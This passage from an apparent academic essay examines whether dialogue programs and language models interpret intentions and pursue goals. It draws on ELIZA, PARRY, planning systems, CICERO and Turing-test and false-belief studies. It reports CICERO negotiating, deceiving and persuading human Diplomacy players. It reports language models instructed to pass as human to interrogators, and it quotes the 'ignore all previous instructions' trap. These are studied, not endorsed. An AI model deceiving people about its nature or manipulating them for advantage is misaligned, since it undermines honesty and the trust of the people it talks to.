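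Her own experiment used 21 pairs of students, with each student at a separate computer. Each saw four squares, one of them grey, and she told them that the grey square was always empty on the director's screen. Halfway through, she secretly changed this. The follower might see an orange fish on a white square and a blue fish on the grey one, while the director now saw both fish on white squares. The director would naturally ask for "the orange fish". A follower who was keeping track of what the director could see would believe he saw only one fish, and might wonder why he mentioned the colour.

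Sixteen of the 21 followers said afterwards that they had suspected the director could sometimes see into the grey square, and they could give examples. Their eye movements fit this. They looked at the grey square less and less during the first half, then more again. Four of the other five had deliberately ignored the grey square. These four would have looked like excellent perspective-takers in the original experiments, but they missed what the director was thinking.

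The follow-up questions directly raised the possibility that the director had seen the hidden object, so some followers may have begun to suspect it only then. The eye movements make it unlikely that this explains the whole result. Rubio-Fernández accepts that the experiment can't show how often people think about each other's minds in everyday talk, but she gives an example in which it seems to happen automatically. If an old lady on a train remarked that it was windy, "just like the day you were born", you would immediately wonder how she knew.

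In a more recent review, *Tracking minds in communication*, Rubio-Fernandez, Berke and Jara-Ettinger argue that people think about each other's minds in real time, even when choosing the simplest words, such as adjectives and articles. For instance, somebody who says "the dog got out" rather than "a dog got out" is assuming that the listener knows which dog. Their argument also challenges the view that thinking about minds is a slow addition to understanding language.

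On this evidence, interpreting intentions is a realistic requirement for genuine conversation if it means being able to consider what the speaker has in mind and often doing so. People would fail a requirement to do this deliberately, or correctly, on every turn.

### Copying instead of interpreting

In *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) propose that priming lets people understand each other with little reasoning about minds. Priming is the tendency for something a person has just heard or said to come to mind more easily. If one person calls a sofa a "couch", the other is likely to do so too. Speakers pick up each other's pronunciation and grammar in the same way.

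In an experiment on grammar, Branigan, Pickering and Cleland had pairs of people take turns describing pictures to each other. One member of each pair followed a script. After hearing their scripted partner say something like "the pirate giving the cake to the sailor", the other person was more likely to say "the nun giving the book to the clown" than "the nun giving the clown the book".

Pickering and Garrod argue that when two speakers become alike in one way, this encourages them to become alike in others. People who use the same words in the same way tend to form the same picture of the situation they are discussing, and they understand each other when their pictures match. The main example is a game in which partners describe positions in a maze. One person might count along the rows, while another traces a path from the starting point. Partners tended to settle on the same method, though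 they rarely discussed which to use.

In this theory, intention-reading is mainly a backup, as it is in Ruth Millikan's account of conventions. When partners notice that they understand the situation differently, they first try something simple, such as repeating the doubtful word as a question. They only reason explicitly about what the other person knows if that fails.

Priming explains how people say things better than it explains what they decide to say. In Grice's garage example, priming could make the passer-by more likely to say "petrol" than "fuel", but it wouldn't make him think of a garage, which the driver hadn't mentioned. Matching words can also hide a misunderstanding. Two friends may both keep saying "next Friday" and turn up a week apart.

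There is also evidence that the copying is not entirely automatic. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan and colleagues (2011) had people play a picture-naming and matching game with a partner they believed to be either a person or a computer. They were more likely to reuse the partner's unusual names if they thought it was a computer, especially an unsophisticated one. The partner's responses didn't depend on what it was supposed to be, so the difference came from what people believed it could understand.

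Copying doesn't account for the passer-by's reply, which is also part of conversation. If conversation were mostly priming, a chatbot would more easily count as genuinely conversing, since it readily picks up a user's vocabulary and style.

### Autistic speakers

Glüer and Pagin (2003), in *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers*, used evidence about autism to argue that some people speak a language without being able to think about thoughts. Their argument has three steps:

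1. Theories like Grice's say that speakers must have thoughts about other people's thoughts.
2. Some autistic people have enough language to count as speakers, but a severely impaired understanding of what it is to have a belief.
3. So theories of this kind are in serious trouble, because they exclude people who plainly can speak.

The evidence for the second step came from false-belief tests. In the version that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used in 1985, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child has to realise that Sally believes something false. Sixteen of the twenty autistic children in the study got this wrong. Most of the children with Down's syndrome got it right, although their language skills were lower on average.

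One reply is that these tests concern beliefs, while the first condition concerns intentions. A child might not understand that Sally can be wrong about where the marble is, but still understand that her own mother wants her to put her shoes on. This reply works better for requests than for statements. On Grice's analysis, someone who tells you that the shop is shut intends you to believe it, so it is harder to see how you could recognise that intention without having a concept of belief.

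Another reply is that the tests also measure other abilities, such as following the story and the question. Happé pooled results from several studies in 1995 and found that autistic participants with better language were more likely to pass. But they typically needed the language skills of a nine-year-old to have an even chance of passing, whereas other children needed those of a four-year-old. Someone with the language of a seven-year-old can hold a conversation, so Grice's theory still has a problem if the tests measure what Glüer and Pagin thought they did.

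Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) later questioned this in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, arguing that the original findings often failed to replicate and that different tests of theory of mind give inconsistent results. Autistic adults also did about as well as other adults in the camera experiment that Rubio-Fernández discusses, but if she is right about such tasks, the result is little evidence about theory of mind.

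The sociologist Damian Milton has argued that when an autistic person and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the difficulty is on both sides. In 2020, Crompton and colleagues tested a related idea by having people pass a story from one to the next in chains of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved the details about as well as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study that Crompton and colleagues published in 2025, with 311 participants, found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. The loss in mixed chains may therefore not be a general effect, but in both studies autistic people passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic people did.

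Retelling a story is different from working out what somebody is hinting at, so these studies don't measure how well anyone interprets intentions. But they do make it much harder to claim that autistic speakers converse without understanding minds, a claim that Glüer and Pagin's argument depended on.

Rakoczy and Behne describe a puzzle about young children that doesn't depend on this evidence about autism. Most three-year-olds fail the false-belief test with Sally and the marble, but a three-year-old who asks why the dog is wet, hears that it has been in the river, and asks whether it can swim is obviously having a conversation. The first condition would exclude her if it required passing false-belief tests, so it has to allow for a simpler grasp of what people want and are trying to do.

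### When people want to stop talking

Two people who are enjoying a conversation may still want different things from it, such as to keep talking or to leave. Mastroianni and colleagues (2021), in *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, asked people about 932 conversations. Some participants described their most recent conversation, usually with somebody they knew well. Others talked to a stranger in a laboratory for as long as they liked, up to 45 minutes, and then each partner separately reported when they had wanted to stop.

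Only about 2% of the laboratory conversations ended when both people wanted them to. Across the two studies, participants wanted conversations to be longer or shorter by about half their actual length, on average. After a twenty-minute conversation, for example, a typical participant might have preferred ten minutes or thirty. Participants had little idea when their partner had wanted to stop, and they underestimated how far their partner's wishes differed from their own.

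People probably remember only roughly when they wanted to leave, especially in the study that asked about past conversations. But errors of a minute or two couldn't account for differences this large.

Mastroianni and colleagues explain the result by noting that people normally hide when they want a conversation to end, usually to avoid being rude. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that people are bad at interpreting intentions. A man who says "That's fascinating" while wanting to go home isn't telling his partner that he wants to leave. If she keeps talking, she has missed a goal he chose not to reveal, but she hasn't misunderstood his remark. People can therefore converse quite well without knowing what their partners want from the conversation, as long as they understand what their partners are telling them.

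The study also shows that people often have independent goals in a conversation: one wants to stop while the other wants to carry on. It doesn't show that genuine conversation requires such a conflict. If both people had wanted to talk for exactly twenty minutes and had done so, their conversation would have been unusually well coordinated but just as genuine. Similarly, the fact that a chatbot never has to leave for another commitment doesn't alone make its conversations less genuine, since a friend with a free evening doesn't have to leave either.

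### What people say about machines that speak

Researchers have also asked people whether machines can do things that seem to require intentions. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Kneer gave participants short stories about a human or a robot and asked whether the character had lied and whether it had intended to deceive. Participants attributed lies and deceptive intentions to the robot about as readily as to the human.

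Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 500 people about three kinds of robot deception. In one story, a care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. In another, a housecleaning robot was secretly filming. In the third, a robot working in a shop complained of pain while moving furniture. Participants objected most to the secret filming and least to the care robot's lie. Some of them blamed the people who built or owned the robots, which is consistent with a theory of proxy speech.

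People also attribute mental states to the chatbots they use. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States and found that about two-thirds thought ChatGPT had at least some capacity for conscious experience. Those who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more of this capacity to it.

These findings don't settle whether a chatbot lies or intends anything. People may say that a chatbot lies in the same way they say that a car refuses to start, without thinking it has made a decision. The stories may also assume what is in dispute. If participants read that a robot *knows* the factory is closed and tells a customer it is open, they are judging an imaginary robot with knowledge, and their answers can't show that a real one knows anything. Even sincere and widespread beliefs about actual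 chatbots could be wrong, since most users know little about how chatbots work and fluent language makes it easy to imagine a mind behind it.

Such judgements are better evidence about what words mean. If nearly everybody agreed that a robot with no feelings had lied, that would be a reason to think the ordinary idea of lying doesn't require feelings. Similarly, a study could describe two systems that give identical replies, only one of which has goals of its own, and ask which of them is having a conversation. The answers would help show whether the ordinary idea of conversation requires having goals of one's own. To find out whether a particular system has such goals, researchers would have to examine the system.

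## Dialogue programs built to infer intentions and pursue goals

Before language models, an engineer who wanted a program to interpret intentions or pursue goals had to decide exactly what it should keep track of. The engineer also had to specify how the program would work out what a speaker intends, a step that a philosopher can leave unexplained. These programs are therefore good evidence of what interpreting intentions and having goals involve.

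### ELIZA and PARRY

ELIZA replied to users without representing intentions or goals. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program in which a keyword triggers one rule that takes the user's sentence apart and another that builds a reply from the pieces. When a user typed that her mother took care of her, the program asked, "who else in your family takes care of you?" It had swapped the pronouns to get "your mother takes care of you", found "mother" among its family words, and put "who else in your family" in front of the words after "mother". It stored nothing about why she had mentioned her mother or what its own question was for.

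Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that neither people nor machines ever understand completely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. A therapist who only wants a patient to keep talking may need to understand very little. Casual typed chat may not require much understanding either, since ELIZA still fools some judges in Turing tests. But a man with ten minutes to catch a train needs the person at the enquiry desk to understand more.

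In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY, which simulated a patient with paranoia. PARRY scored how malevolent the interviewer seemed and acted to protect itself, for instance by turning hostile or evasive. According to the reference site History of Information, it also had beliefs and a conversational strategy, which made it more advanced than ELIZA.

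PARRY therefore met both conditions in a crude way. Its score estimated the interviewer's intentions towards it, and its goal of protecting itself could conflict with his goal of finding out what was wrong. But judging that somebody means harm is different from understanding what he means by a remark, since even a guard dog can judge that somebody means harm without understanding what he says.

Colby (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, asked whether experts could tell the program PARRY from real patients. Some psychiatrists conducted the interviews by teleprinter. Others read the transcripts and tried to pick out the program, but did about as well as if they had guessed. The researchers also sent transcripts to computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right (48%, 95% confidence interval 36% to 60%).

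Paranoia is convenient to simulate because it hides misunderstandings. If a patient ignores a question and accuses the interviewer of prying, a psychiatrist may take this for a symptom. A program that hasn't understood the question can respond the same way and seem just as paranoid. The experiment shows that PARRY's written replies resembled those of paranoid patients, which was what Colby wanted to know, but it is very weak evidence that PARRY interpreted anyone's intentions. The researchers also admitted that they couldn't tell from the result how to improve the model.

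### A railway clerk that infers the passenger's plan

From the mid-1970s, most researchers on language-understanding programs assumed that a speaker is carrying out a plan, and that the hearer's job is to discover the plan and see how the utterance fits into it. Perrault, Allen and Cohen (1978), in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, applied this idea to an information clerk at a railway station in Toronto. A passenger says only, "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The simulated clerk finds an answer as follows:

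1. It assumes that people at the desk want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one.
2. It treats the words as a request for information about a train to Windsor, with 3:15 as the time of either departure or arrival.
3. Every arriving train has Toronto as its destination, so a train to Windsor must be leaving. The passenger probably wants to board it.
4. To board it, he needs to know when and where it leaves. He has mentioned the time himself, but he probably doesn't know the place.
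5. It removes this obstacle by answering, "Gate 8."

The passenger hasn't used a verb or mentioned a gate, and the clerk doesn't have to turn his words into a complete question before answering. Looking for obstacles also explains why a good answer can contain more than the person asked for. If somebody asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, the clerk can say, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." "Two blocks east" would mislead somebody asking for the nearest service station if it were closed. Grice's passer-by seems to have reasoned similarly when he heard that the driver had no petrol and told him about a garage.

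Sometimes a question fits more than one plan. "When is the Windsor train?" could come from someone travelling to Windsor or from someone meeting a friend arriving from there. The clerk then sets itself the goal of finding out which. It asks, "The train to Windsor?" and, when the speaker says "Yes", answers, "3:15."

To do any of this, the program needs beliefs about the passenger's beliefs, and they have to be of the right kind. Let B mean "the passenger believes that", and compare two formulas:

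- B(∃x: the train leaves from gate x)
- ∃x B(the train leaves from gate x)

According to the top formula, the passenger believes that the train leaves from some gate, as almost any passenger does. According to the bottom one, he believes of a particular gate that the train leaves from it. The clerk should tell him the gate when the top formula is true and the bottom one is false. The distinction also matters to the passenger, who asks because he thinks the clerk knows the gate. He can think this without knowing the gate himself.

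Perrault and colleagues also worked out how many levels of such beliefs a program needs. It has to represent what the other person believes to handle a disagreement. Lying requires a further level, the other person's false belief about what the program believes.

Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, used this method to separate noticing what someone wants from understanding a request. Suppose Ann asks Ben, "Can you tell me the secret?" Ben might take this as a question about whether he is free to, guess that she would like to know the secret, and kindly tell her. Or he might recognise that she *intended* him to see that she wanted to know, in which case she has asked him for the secret. He says the same thing either way, but he recognises a communicative intention of the kind Grice described only in the second case.

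The program uses a simple rule to infer that if Ann wants to do something, she plausibly wants its effects. A more complex rule applies the same inference to what Ann wants Ben to *recognise*. If she wants him to recognise that she intends to do something, she plausibly wants him to recognise that she intends its effects. No rule guarantees a correct conclusion, so the program must also rate how plausible each conclusion is. For example, if Ann already knows that Ben can pass the salt, "Can you pass the salt?" is unlikely to be only a question about his abilities.

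Perrault and Allen tested a program that simulated a railway clerk and identified the speech acts in simple English sentences. They reported that it handled all the examples in their article. This shows that the theory was precise enough to run as a program, but not that the program could have dealt with the public. It relied heavily on the assumption that everyone at the desk wants to board a train or meet one, so it might well have sent a journalist who was checking how often the 3:15 to Windsor ran late to Gate 8.

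The researchers knew that their theory covered only dialogues in which two parties cooperate on a single task and never change the subject. In one example they left unsolved, a secretary tells a shady businessman that the tax authorities are on the phone, and he replies, "I'm not here." Any secretary would know what to do, though the sentence is plainly false. Interpreting intentions in general would take much more knowledge of what people want than the clerk had.

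The clerk also shows that a program can infer goals well without having goals that differ from its partner's. Perrault and colleagues listed adopting other agents' goals among the processes that anyone in a cooperative dialogue must have. A shop assistant may do this when a customer asks where the steaks are and he replies, "How many do you want?" He has inferred that she wants steaks and decided to fetch them, even if she had meant to fetch them herself. The clerk likewise adopts the passenger's goal of catching the train, and it has no aim that could lead it to withhold the gate number.

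### Answering without sharing a goal

Traum and Allen pointed out in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (1994) that the clerk's helpfulness makes it a poor model of people who answer questions without wanting to help. James Allen had designed the clerk's algorithms, so he was partly criticising his own earlier work.

If a stranger asks you the time, you will probably answer, even though you share no plan with him and may not care whether he finds out. If you don't know the time, you will probably tell him so. The theory that you answer because you have adopted his goal doesn't easily explain this, since saying "I don't know" doesn't achieve that goal. A politician at a press conference may even be determined to keep a reporter from learning the answer, and still feel she has to say something.

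Traum and Allen argued that questions create obligations under rules that people learn as they grow up. People must keep their promises and either accept or refuse requests. If a remark makes no sense, the hearer must address the problem, for example by asking what it meant. People can break these rules, but others may hold them to account.

An obligation can be contrary to a person's goals, as when a child has to apologise for hitting her little brother. She may also want to avoid a worse punishment, and that goal could explain why she obeys the rule. But without the rule, it would be hard to explain why she has to apologise and can't just give her brother a sweet.

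They built these rules into part of TRAINS, a system that helped a user plan rail freight. It kept one list of what it owed the user and another of what the user owed it, and stored its goals separately. It normally dealt with the newest obligation first. When it had the turn, it went through its possible tasks in a fixed order:

1. Meet any obligations.
2. Say anything it already intends to say.
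3. Check that both parties have understood what was said, which researchers call *grounding*.
4. Consider any proposals that one party has made and the other hasn't accepted.
5. Work on its larger goals, such as completing the freight plan.

If nothing on the list needed attention, it handed the turn back or tried to end the conversation.

In one exchange, the user wants to send a boxcar of oranges to Bath by eight in the morning. He says there are oranges at Corning and adds, "Right?" This obliges the program to respond, so it checks its records and replies, "Right." If he instead states the original task, hears "Okay", and says nothing more, the program has no obligation to meet. It then turns to its lower-priority goal of making a plan and can propose an engine to move the boxcar. Traum and Allen attribute following the other person's lead to obligations and taking the lead to goals.

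This division helps clarify the second condition. A program that had only obligations could answer questions without wanting anything, much as someone can tell the stranger the time without caring whether he has it. But the program would have no reason to suggest an engine. A partner may therefore need goals to lead a conversation, even if it doesn't need them for every reply. Obligations alone would not meet Denis's requirement that the parties be able to change the direction of an exchange.

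Traum and Allen also thought that everyday exchanges rarely require complex reasoning about intentions. Their program still had to interpret the user to some extent. When he said that they had better ship the oranges, it had to recognise a suggestion as well as a statement before it could accept. But it often didn't need a theory of why he was asking. The freight task also revealed little about how the program would deal with someone whose goals it didn't share, because the user and the system wanted the same plan. The design allowed the program to refuse to answer, as the politician might, but the published example contains no refusal.

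### CICERO

Diplomacy is a board game in which players' goals conflict. Seven players, each in charge of a European power before the First World War, try to capture territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private, then submit their moves at the same time. An army can help another player's army advance, so players need allies, but no promise is binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe CICERO, a program Meta built to play the game against people in ordinary English.

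CICERO used a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which its developers trained on internet text and then on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. A separate planner decided what to do. Suppose CICERO is playing Austria and has asked Italy for help attacking Bohemia, and Italy wants help attacking Bulgaria in return.

CICERO first predicts what all the other players will do, using the positions on the board and the messages so far. Its predictions account for both how strong each possible move is and how likely a human would be to make it. Italy's request could therefore change CICERO's prediction of where the Italian armies will go.

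It then chooses the moves that should work best for Austria, given those predictions. It also chooses moves for Italy to make, picking the ones with the highest expected value for CICERO among those Italy seems reasonably likely to agree to. The railway clerk inferred the passenger's goal in order to achieve it, whereas CICERO uses its predictions of what Italy might accept to get something for itself.

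The planner passes both sets of moves to the language model, which writes a message to fit them. If the plan is to help Italy move into Bulgaria, CICERO might agree and say which army will provide the support. It runs its draft messages through filters meant to remove any that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically unwise. It plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

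To teach the language model to follow a plan, the researchers had to label each message in the human games with the moves it was about. The moves players went on to make were unreliable labels because players lie and change their minds, so the researchers trained another model to predict moves from dialogue that seemed truthful and used its predictions instead. Before each prediction, they added an invented message in which the players reached an agreement. On a small test set, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

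Experts then rated messages written for 126 situations, before any filtering:

| What the model received | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | Particularly high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Dialogue and game position | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Dialogue, game position and plan | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Having a plan made the messages better, but most of them still fell short of high quality, which is one reason for the filters.

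Bakhtin and colleagues call the planned moves "intents". These specify what Austria and Italy will do with their armies, whereas a communicative intention in Grice's sense would include what Austria wants Italy to believe. The researchers considered richer intents, such as giving a message a particular tone, but found them harder to label and harder for the planner to choose. CICERO's interpretation of other players was also narrow, since its planner used their messages mainly to predict moves.

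Within those limits it was very successful. The researchers entered it anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Over 40 games it sent 5,277 messages and scored more than twice the human average. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### Whether CICERO won by talking

A good planner might have won many of those games with mediocre conversation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, first by having seven copies of CICERO play each other in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three used ordinary English. In another third, only their messages about moves got through. In the rest, they sent random messages from old games, which looked like negotiation but usually had nothing to do with the position.

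The country a copy played mattered much more than how it communicated. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centres, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.6. The best form of communication added only 0.2 compared with random messages, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9, so it may have had no benefit.

This experiment probably understates the value of talking to people. Copies of the same program plan in the same way, so they may predict each other quite well without exchanging messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore ran about two dozen games between CICERO and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They asked the players to record which opponents they thought were AI and which messages they thought were lies.

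They also compared promises with moves. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment. If Germany plans to move to the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded it. The researchers recorded what the human players planned before negotiating and used CICERO's internal plans. They trained another program to extract the promised moves from messages, and acknowledged that it made mistakes. Their definition of a broken commitment also includes honest changes of plan.

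CICERO won nearly every game, even against top players. But people could reliably identify it, and it deceived and persuaded them less than human players did. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe its messages as transactional and conclude that it relied more on strategy than on the alliances good human players build.

The finding about deception partly reflects CICERO's design. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted CICERO to be honest and coordinate well, so they based its messages on the moves it planned to make that turn. A player who rarely lies can still be a good conversation partner. The finding about persuasion is more informative, because CICERO was often trying to get other players to do something. It could work out which request would benefit it most without being especially good at getting people to agree.

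So the league results can't show that CICERO had mastered conversation, but its weak persuasion doesn't show that it failed to converse, because a poor negotiator who asks for support, understands the refusal and tries another offer is still conversing. CICERO's planner modeled people only as players, which is a more serious limitation. If the person playing Italy had said he was distracted because his father had just died, the language model might have offered condolences, since it was trained on messages between people. But the planner could have used the news only to revise its predictions about Italy's armies.

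CICERO pursued goals, because it changed its plans and messages to capture more supply centres. Its goals were also independent, because other players wanted the same supply centres. Nobody at Meta told it to seek Italy's help against Bohemia, so in that sense it worked out its smaller aims for itself, as Dennett's robot does. But its designers gave it the aim of winning, and by stricter criteria for owning a goal, such as being able to question it, that aim wasn't its own. Human players also get the aim of winning from the rules of the game, but unlike CICERO, they can decide that a friendship matters more and give up a supply centre.

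## Tests of whether language models interpret intentions

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that most people would quickly notice that a machine has no intentions, because it couldn't react properly as a conversation developed. The evidence at the time supported them. OpenAI's GPT-2, the most recent language model they discussed, had answered only 4.1% of questions correctly in a test that asked things like which US state is the largest by land mass.

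They didn't consider Turing's test a useful criterion of general intelligence, but it is a good way to check this forecast because the judges are trying to spot a machine.

### A three-party Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had an "interrogator" exchange typed messages with two "witnesses" at once, a person and a program. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, took turns as interrogator and human witness. They played 1,023 games, which typically had about eight messages each.

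Many earlier studies used only one witness at a time, so a trusting interrogator could call every witness human. In this design, an interrogator who picks the program as the human has to reject a real person. If people can't tell the two apart, interrogators should pick the program about half the time.

The researchers tested GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. They told each language model that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each program as the human.

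| Program | Online participants | Undergraduates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than the people it competed against in both groups. The result for LLaMa is less certain. Undergraduates picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is consistent with a true rate between about 36% and 55%, so they may have been slightly better than chance at spotting it.

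Because five-minute games are short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 online participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa with the persona in 56%, but ELIZA in 17%.

Landgrebe and Smith's forecast was wrong about short typed chats. Most people did not recognize the machine, even though they knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right about conversations that last for hours, or about speech, where a partner also has to deal with gestures and tone of voice.

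The models may also have had no intentions without anyone being able to tell. In that case, the claim that machines lack intentions could still be true, but the argument that people would notice because the machines would converse badly would be wrong. Anyone who says these models weren't really conversing now needs evidence other than the impression they make in 15 minutes.

### What the interrogators were judging

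Interrogators mostly didn't try to find out whether a witness understood them. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about topics such as opinions, feelings and experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about the witness's writing style, such as a typo, and next most often about how smoothly the conversation went.

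An interrogator's verdict may have little to do with understanding, as ELIZA's score shows. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, and some interrogators judged it human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic. A reply that ignores the question can seem to come from a bored person. The shy, slangy persona may have helped the language models much as paranoia helped PARRY, because people don't expect long or attentive answers from such a person.

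But this can't explain the whole result. Interrogators compared each program with a real person, and a program that kept missing the point would usually have seemed less human than that person, as ELIZA did. The language models' replies must therefore have been reasonably relevant to what the interrogators said. The test can't show whether this was because the models interpreted the interrogators' intentions or because of some other process.

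Interrogators who said something bizarre, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", were the most accurate. A human witness can see that the command is a trap for a machine, and may joke about it. To respond the same way, a program would have to consider why the interrogator typed it, or have learned how people respond to such traps. But few interrogators tried these tactics, and those who did may simply have been better at the game.

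The effect of the persona is more informative about whether the models interpret intentions. All the language models had the goal of seeming human, and to work out how, a model has to consider what an interrogator expects people to be like. GPT-4.5 could play a convincing young person when somebody described one, but it didn't come up with an equally convincing character on its own. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take".

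Jones and Bergen argue that using the persona didn't make the test unfair, since every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass, but less so if the question is whether it can work out what another person is thinking, because the researchers did part of that work by giving it the persona. They didn't test GPT-5 without the persona, so their results can't show whether newer models need this help.

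### False-belief tests

Psychological tests of theory of mind check more directly whether a model can keep track of what somebody believes. Tiehen reproduces an updated version of the test with Sally's marble, which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave to GPT-4 in 2023. Alice puts a photo in the "photos" folder of a Dropbox account that she shares with Bob. Bob moves it to a folder called "tmp", and neither he nor Dropbox notifies her. The model has to say where Alice will look for the photo.

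Someone with a theory of mind could reason as follows:

1. The photo is now in "tmp".
2. Alice put it in "photos", and didn't see Bob move it.
3. Nobody has told her that it moved, so she still believes it is in "photos".
4. People look for things where they believe them to be, so she will look in "photos".

A system that tracked the photo's location but not Alice's beliefs would answer "tmp". GPT-4 answered "photos" and added that Alice had no reason to expect that Bob had moved the file.

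The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 a range of false-belief tests and reported in 2023 that it did as well as six-year-old children. He suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning to produce better text. Tomer Ullman found in the same year that small changes to these tests made GPT-3.5 do much worse, which suggested that it had memorised answers from its training text.

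A small change to a familiar puzzle is a good test. Suppose Dropbox does notify Alice that Bob has moved the photo. She should now look in "tmp", but a system that merely recognises the puzzle will still answer "photos". Researchers who later reported high scores knew about this objection and tried to allow for it.

In 2024 Strachan and colleagues added tests that are closer to conversation. One involved irony, such as saying "Nice job!" to someone who has made a mess. Another involved faux pas, such as a guest saying she dislikes the curtains without realising her host has just bought them. The best models matched or beat people on everything except faux pas. The researchers suspected that the models understood the faux pas better than their answers showed.

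Street and colleagues tested reasoning about beliefs about beliefs in the same year. Tiehen illustrates the sixth order with a sentence much like this one: Ann knows that Ben thinks that Carl wants Dora to suspect that Ed hopes that Flo expects rain. GPT-4 answered 93% of sixth-order questions correctly, and human adults answered 82% correctly. This result is impressive but has little to do with conversation, because the railway clerk program of the 1970s needed only a few such levels to help a passenger, and people who get lost at the sixth level can still talk to each other.

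These studies used models that are now several generations old, so their errors are a poor guide to those of current models. The tests are also limited, even for newer models, because the researcher asks what Alice believes, which nobody does in a conversation. Suppose Bob tells a chatbot that he has moved the photo, that Alice is presenting it at three, and that he is about to go to lunch. A good partner would suggest that he tell Alice where it is before he leaves. To do that, the chatbot must work out what Alice believes and also notice that her belief matters.

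A model could pass the first kind of test and fail the second. *SimpleToM*, a 2024 paper by Gu and colleagues, describes a gap between language models' "explicit" inference about minds and their "implicit" application of it. Interpreting intentions in conversation depends much more on the implicit application.

### Tiehen's explanation of the scores

Tiehen argues that language models can't have a theory of mind, and he accepts that he would be wrong if they had even a six-year-old's. He therefore needs another explanation of their test scores, which he bases on the difference between mental states and the words for them.

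Tiehen thinks that language models pass theory-of-mind tests by learning associations between words. A child who sees Joanna crying can't see Joanna's pain and has to infer it as a hidden cause of the crying. A language model that reads "Joanna is crying because she is in pain" has both "crying" and "pain" in the text, and can learn that the words go together without inferring anything hidden. If children could read other people's pains as easily as words on a page, he says, they would never have needed a theory of mind.

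A test can measure an ability in people without measuring it in machines. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in her head must have an excellent memory, but nobody would conclude that a calculator has one because it gets the right answer. High scores on false-belief tests likewise can't establish how a model got them.

However, Tiehen's explanation fits the sentence about Joanna better than the story about the photo. That story doesn't state what Alice believes, and the answer is the name of a folder. To get it right, a model has to combine who moved the file, who saw the move and who heard about it. Tiehen could say that this is also a pattern in text, because characters in stories usually carry on as before if nobody tells them something has changed. But a model that applied the pattern correctly to marbles, files and railway timetables would have learned something quite general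 about how people's information affects what they do.

The remaining question is whether what the model learned is causal. Altered stories can help answer it. Researchers change one fact, such as whether Dropbox notified Alice, and check whether the model's prediction changes as it should. GPT-3.5's failures fit Tiehen's explanation. If a model succeeded with many unfamiliar changes, his explanation would become less plausible, because the model's associations would have to be about as flexible as a theory. Tiehen mentions Ullman's altered stories mainly to set them aside. He relies on the more general point that success on new stories wouldn't prove that a model used the same mechanism as people, and no test score could refute that.

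### The behaviour Tiehen says is missing

Tiehen also argues that a system with a theory of mind would use it all the time, as people do in nearly all their dealings with each other. A language model can't stack blocks, but it can affect people's minds with words, so he would expect one that understood minds to use threats, pleas, unprompted questions and offers of information to get what it wanted. He finds very little evidence that models do this.

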